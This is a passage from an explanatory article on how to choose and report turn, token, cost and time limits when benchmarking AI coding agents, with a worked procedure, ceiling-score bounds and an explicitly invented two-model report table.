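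For memory and processor limits, Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher cut-off, close enough together that scores at the two differ only by noise, and publishing the ratio between them. The equivalent for turns is to compare scores at the chosen limit with scores at a much higher one. Small experiments are noisy, though, so finding no difference on 50 tasks is weak evidence that the limit doesn't affect scores.

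These recommendations do not include a specific number of turns. Run lengths differ between models, harnesses and tasks, so any number would soon go out of date.

### A procedure for setting the limit

An evaluator can combine this advice into six steps:

1. Decide whether the score should represent the model's ceiling, its performance in typical use or its rank among other models. For typical use, copy the limit and messages of the tool that people will use, and go straight to step 5.
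2. Run a pilot without a tight limit, using every model and a random selection of tasks from each level of difficulty. Keep a generous spending cap to end runs that are stuck in a loop.
3. For each model, plot the lengths of successful and failed runs, and the score at every possible limit.
4. Choose a limit at which the curve is flat for every model. An average over models can look flat while one of them is still improving.
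5. In the main test, record why each run ended: a submission, the turn limit, another cap, a full context window or a technical fault.
6. Grade both the submitted patch and the code in the repository when the run stopped.

#### How flat is flat enough

The records from step 5 put bounds on the ceiling. Let *S*(*B*) be the completion-only score under a silent limit of *B* turns, and let *E*(*B*) be the share of runs that the turn limit or any other cap stopped. The ceiling *p* then satisfies

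*S*(*B*) ≤ *p* ≤ *S*(*B*) + *E*(*B*),

apart from sampling error. A higher limit can change only the results of runs that a cap stopped. If a model scores 70% and caps stopped 2% of its runs, its ceiling is between 70% and 72%. If caps stopped 20%, the ceiling could be anywhere up to 90%.

The upper bound is often too high, because many of the stopped runs would have failed anyway. If the curve looks flat but the exhaustion rate stays high, the evaluator can continue a random sample of the stopped runs, as described in the second section, to estimate how many would have succeeded.

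Small pilots can miss long runs. If none of 60 independent pilot runs reaches the cap, the true share of runs that reach it could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a share above 3% takes about 100 runs, none of which reach the cap.

The evaluator should repeat the check for each new model and harness. METR (2026) first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in every harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the score showed no clear plateau as token use increased, so METR ran the measurement again with 32 million tokens.

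Some curves don't flatten. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. If that pattern continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The evaluator has to stop somewhere, and should report the last score as a lower bound, along with how fast it was still rising.

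#### Whether to announce the limit

METR's survey advises telling agents both their budget and the scoring rule, because someone with a day to finish a job works differently from someone with a week. But if agents know the limit, the evaluator can't use a single set of runs to find their scores at lower limits. Whether to announce the limit should therefore depend on step 1. To measure a ceiling, the evaluator can set an unannounced limit far above the usual run length, which does little harm and gives the whole curve of scores across turn limits. To measure typical use, the evaluator should show the agent whatever the real tool shows it. For a ranking under a tight limit, agents should know the limit, and the evaluator needs separate runs for each limit tested.

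### What to report

The table below is an invented report on two models, E and F, with 100 tasks and three attempts at each. Its first column lists what an evaluator should state.

| Item | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | one model call, with its actions and results | same |
| Turn limit | 150 | 150 |
| Other caps | 3 hours per run, none on tokens or cost | same |
| What the agent knew | nothing about either limit | same |
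| What happened at a limit | the harness ended the run and graded the code as it stood | same |
| Attempts | 3 per task, results averaged | same |
| Correct patch submitted by turn 50 | 22% | 55% |
| By turn 100 | 54% | 63% |
| By turn 150 | 66% | 64% |
| Correct at turn 150, including unsubmitted code | 71% | 64% |
| Runs stopped by the turn limit | 18% | 2% |
| Runs stopped by the time limit | 0% | 1% |
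| Median run | 88 turns | 41 turns |
| Tokens per run, including rereading | 4.1 million | 1.2 million |
| Average cost per run | $1.80 | $0.90 |

If the evaluator had published only the scores at turn 150, the models would look equal, because a gap of 2 points on 100 tasks means very little. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, which has five times as many tasks, and found that a score based on one attempt per task could still vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt they used. The table therefore includes the number of attempts.

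The other rows show that the models differ greatly. Model F has almost reached its ceiling, which is between 64% and 67%. Model E's ceiling is between 66% and 84%, because the turn limit stopped 18% of its runs. An evaluator who wants to know which model can solve more should therefore raise the limit and test model E again. Raising the limit for model F could add at most 3 points.

Model F is the better choice for someone whose coding tool stops after 50 turns, because it leads by 33 points there. It is also cheaper at the full limit, at about $1.41 per solved task compared with $2.73 for model E. But if the tool allows 150 turns and keeps unfinished edits, model E's 71% is the relevant figure, provided the user can recognise a working patch. These figures don't predict how model E would do in a tool with a countdown, where it might submit much sooner, as Claude 4 Sonnet did in Gao and Peng's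 experiment.

Anthropic defines the outcome of a test as the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists. Model E's unsubmitted fixes are successes under that definition, but a report with both scores lets readers apply the stricter rule if they need it.

A report should date its costs and break them down into cached and uncached tokens, because prices change. Kapoor and colleagues use the prices of 24 September 2025 and note that OpenAI's o3 had become 80% cheaper since its release. A report should also have a version number that changes when the limits change. Epoch AI gave its February 2026 update a new version number and removed the older results from its default graph.

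### Equal turns, tokens, money or time

There is no neutral way to give two models the same budget. Each unit favours certain habits.

An equal turn limit is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on prices or server speed. But it favours models that do more in each turn, by reasoning at length or combining several commands. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to combine commands, without making it better at repairing software.

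Giving each agent the same number of tokens removes that advantage but creates others. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same file may use up more of one model's budget than another's. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model. If the budget includes rereading, counting it puts an agent that works in many short turns at a disadvantage, even when caching avoids most of the computation for rereading.

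Giving every model the same dollar budget comes closest to what a buyer cares about, but it leaves expensive models with few tokens. At the prices Kapoor and colleagues used, $1 buys about 67,000 uncached input tokens from Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 million from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Opus 4.1 was among the models with the best accuracy at a given budget on three of eight benchmarks when they measured the budget in tokens, but on only one when they measured it in dollars. A ranking at equal cost may also become outdated when a company changes its prices.

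Giving each agent the same amount of time suits someone who is waiting for the result, but the scores then depend partly on the speed of the provider's servers. Kapoor and colleagues decided against ranking agents by speed because they ran so many tests at once that providers' rate limits could distort the times. Anthropic suggests repeating public tests at different times and on different days to average out such effects.

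The alternative is to test each model with the harness and turn limit that suit it best. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its authors' own views, recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the frontier of ability, and a standard harness for comparing models. Changing the harness alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Using the best settings helps show what a model can do, but it favours whoever puts the most effort into tuning. The post also warns that tuning a harness for each model risks overfitting the harness to the benchmark.

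The fairest way to rank models is probably to run them all in one harness with a limit so high that it hardly affects any of them, since the choice of unit for the limit then matters least. The evaluator can record turns, tokens, dollars and time on the same runs, and publish the score against each. Readers who care about cost can then use the dollar curve to find the scores at their own budget.

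A tight common limit is still useful for tracking progress over time. AISI has estimated its cybersecurity trend at a fixed 2.5 million tokens per task. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps the limit so that results stay comparable, and because success rates without it are too high for calculating time horizons. A low limit can therefore keep an easy benchmark useful for telling models apart, but the scores then measure what models achieve on a small token budget. Continuing the old series and adding a second at a high budget would keep results comparable over time and also show what models can achieve with more tokens.

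#### Limits based on a percentile of run length

Gao and Peng set their highest limit at the 75th percentile of each model's unlimited run lengths. This is a sensible way to control costs because it stops only the longest and most expensive quarter of runs, and a countdown of remaining turns lets many of those finish early.

The same limit is unsuitable for measuring a ceiling because it is set to stop a quarter of the runs. With a silent limit, the exhaustion rate is 25%, so the ceiling could be up to 25 points above the score. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 63% with a silent limit at its 75th percentile, so its ceiling could be from 63% to 88%. It scored 75% with no limit.

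A percentile also gives each model a different limit. A model that takes unnecessary steps gets more turns than one that works directly, and if its developers train it to use fewer turns, its limit falls and still cuts off a quarter of its runs. If the pilot had its own cap, the percentile will be too low because the longest pilot runs were already cut short.

### Expense, realism and deadlines

One objection to high limits is that few evaluators can afford them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of about $800 for testing one agent on eight of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because they expected the test to cost $20,000.

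A high silent limit adds nothing to the cost of runs that finish early. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost $5,000, which is a lot for a university group but not for a company launching a model. An evaluator with less money can use the high limit on a random sample of tasks and the usual limit on the rest. This makes the estimate of the ceiling less precise, but with a low limit on every task, the evaluator would get a precise score without knowing how far it was from the ceiling.

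#### Users have budgets too

A score at $200 per task is of little use to someone who will pay $2, which is a good reason to publish scores at small budgets, as a budget curve does. Scores at large budgets are useful to someone assessing risk, who needs to know what a well-funded attacker could do. Prices also fall, as AISI points out, so a budget that is too expensive today may soon be ordinary.

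For users who want one recommended budget, Irregular proposes cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, because almost no attempts succeed, and rises again at large ones, because the agent mostly prolongs runs that are unlikely to succeed. AISI suggests looking for the budget between these extremes where cost per success is lowest.

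That point is a good budget for a buyer but can be well below the ceiling. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks for $120 under one limit, and 66 for $180 under a higher one. Cost per success rises from $2.00 to $2.73, which favours the lower limit, but the higher limit solves six more tasks at $10 each. A company that would otherwise pay an engineer $100 for each of those repairs should choose the higher limit.

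#### Finishing on time is a skill

A professional who never meets deadlines is doing the job badly, and it seems reasonable to judge an agent the same way. Anthropic makes a similar point about computing resources. Tight limits reward efficient work, while generous limits reward agents that use the resources available to them, and both are legitimate things to test.

An agent can show that it manages time well only if it knows the deadline. In guidelines on bringing out a model's full abilities, METR (2024) distinguished between reasons for running out of budget. If the evaluator set the wrong limit, or the agent knowingly chose an approach that would not fit, METR treated the failure as spurious and told evaluators to correct it. If the agent sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how many tokens different approaches would need, the failure reflected a real limitation. Running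 out because of careful checking fell in between, since the same care might help on another task. METR described these categories as informed guesses, but they show why a single count of timeouts can't measure time management.

An evaluator can measure the skill directly by reporting the adaptation gain together with the agent's scores under the announced limit and under a high one. The gap between those two scores shows how much the limit lowers the agent's score even when the agent tries to work within it.

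### Cheaper ways to draw the curve

The most efficient way to draw a budget curve is to do one set of long runs with a silent limit and use them to work out the results at lower limits. METR did this with tokens in its check on Claude Code, and also looked for a sudden rise in success just before the cap, which would suggest that the agent was rushing to submit. The method works only for limits below the one used, because a run that stopped at turn 150 can't show what would have happened by turn 200.

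Rerunning only the failed tasks under a higher limit raises the score even if the extra turns are useless, because each failed task gets another attempt. If an agent failed 40 tasks and has a 30% chance of solving each one on any new attempt, rerunning them would add about 12 successes through luck alone. Evaluators can avoid this by resuming the stopped runs from where they ended, if the harness saved both the conversation and the state of the computer.

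Forecasting scores at large budgets from cheap runs would save the most money, but AISI lists how to do this as an open question. The simplest method is to assume that each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points. This would have overestimated the gain on SWE-Bench Pro. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 13 points, as estimated in an earlier section. At that rate, going from 16 million to 30 million should have added 3.5 points, but McFadyen and colleagues measured 0.3.

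The same method can also predict scores that are far too low. Model A in the second section scores 4% at 30 turns and 8% at 40. Extending that trend on a logarithmic scale predicts 26% at 150 turns, but the model would score 80%. Short runs give almost no information about a model if most of its successes come later. A forecast is safer if the evaluator has already tested similar models on the same benchmark at high budgets, and safer still if a few long runs of the new model confirm it.
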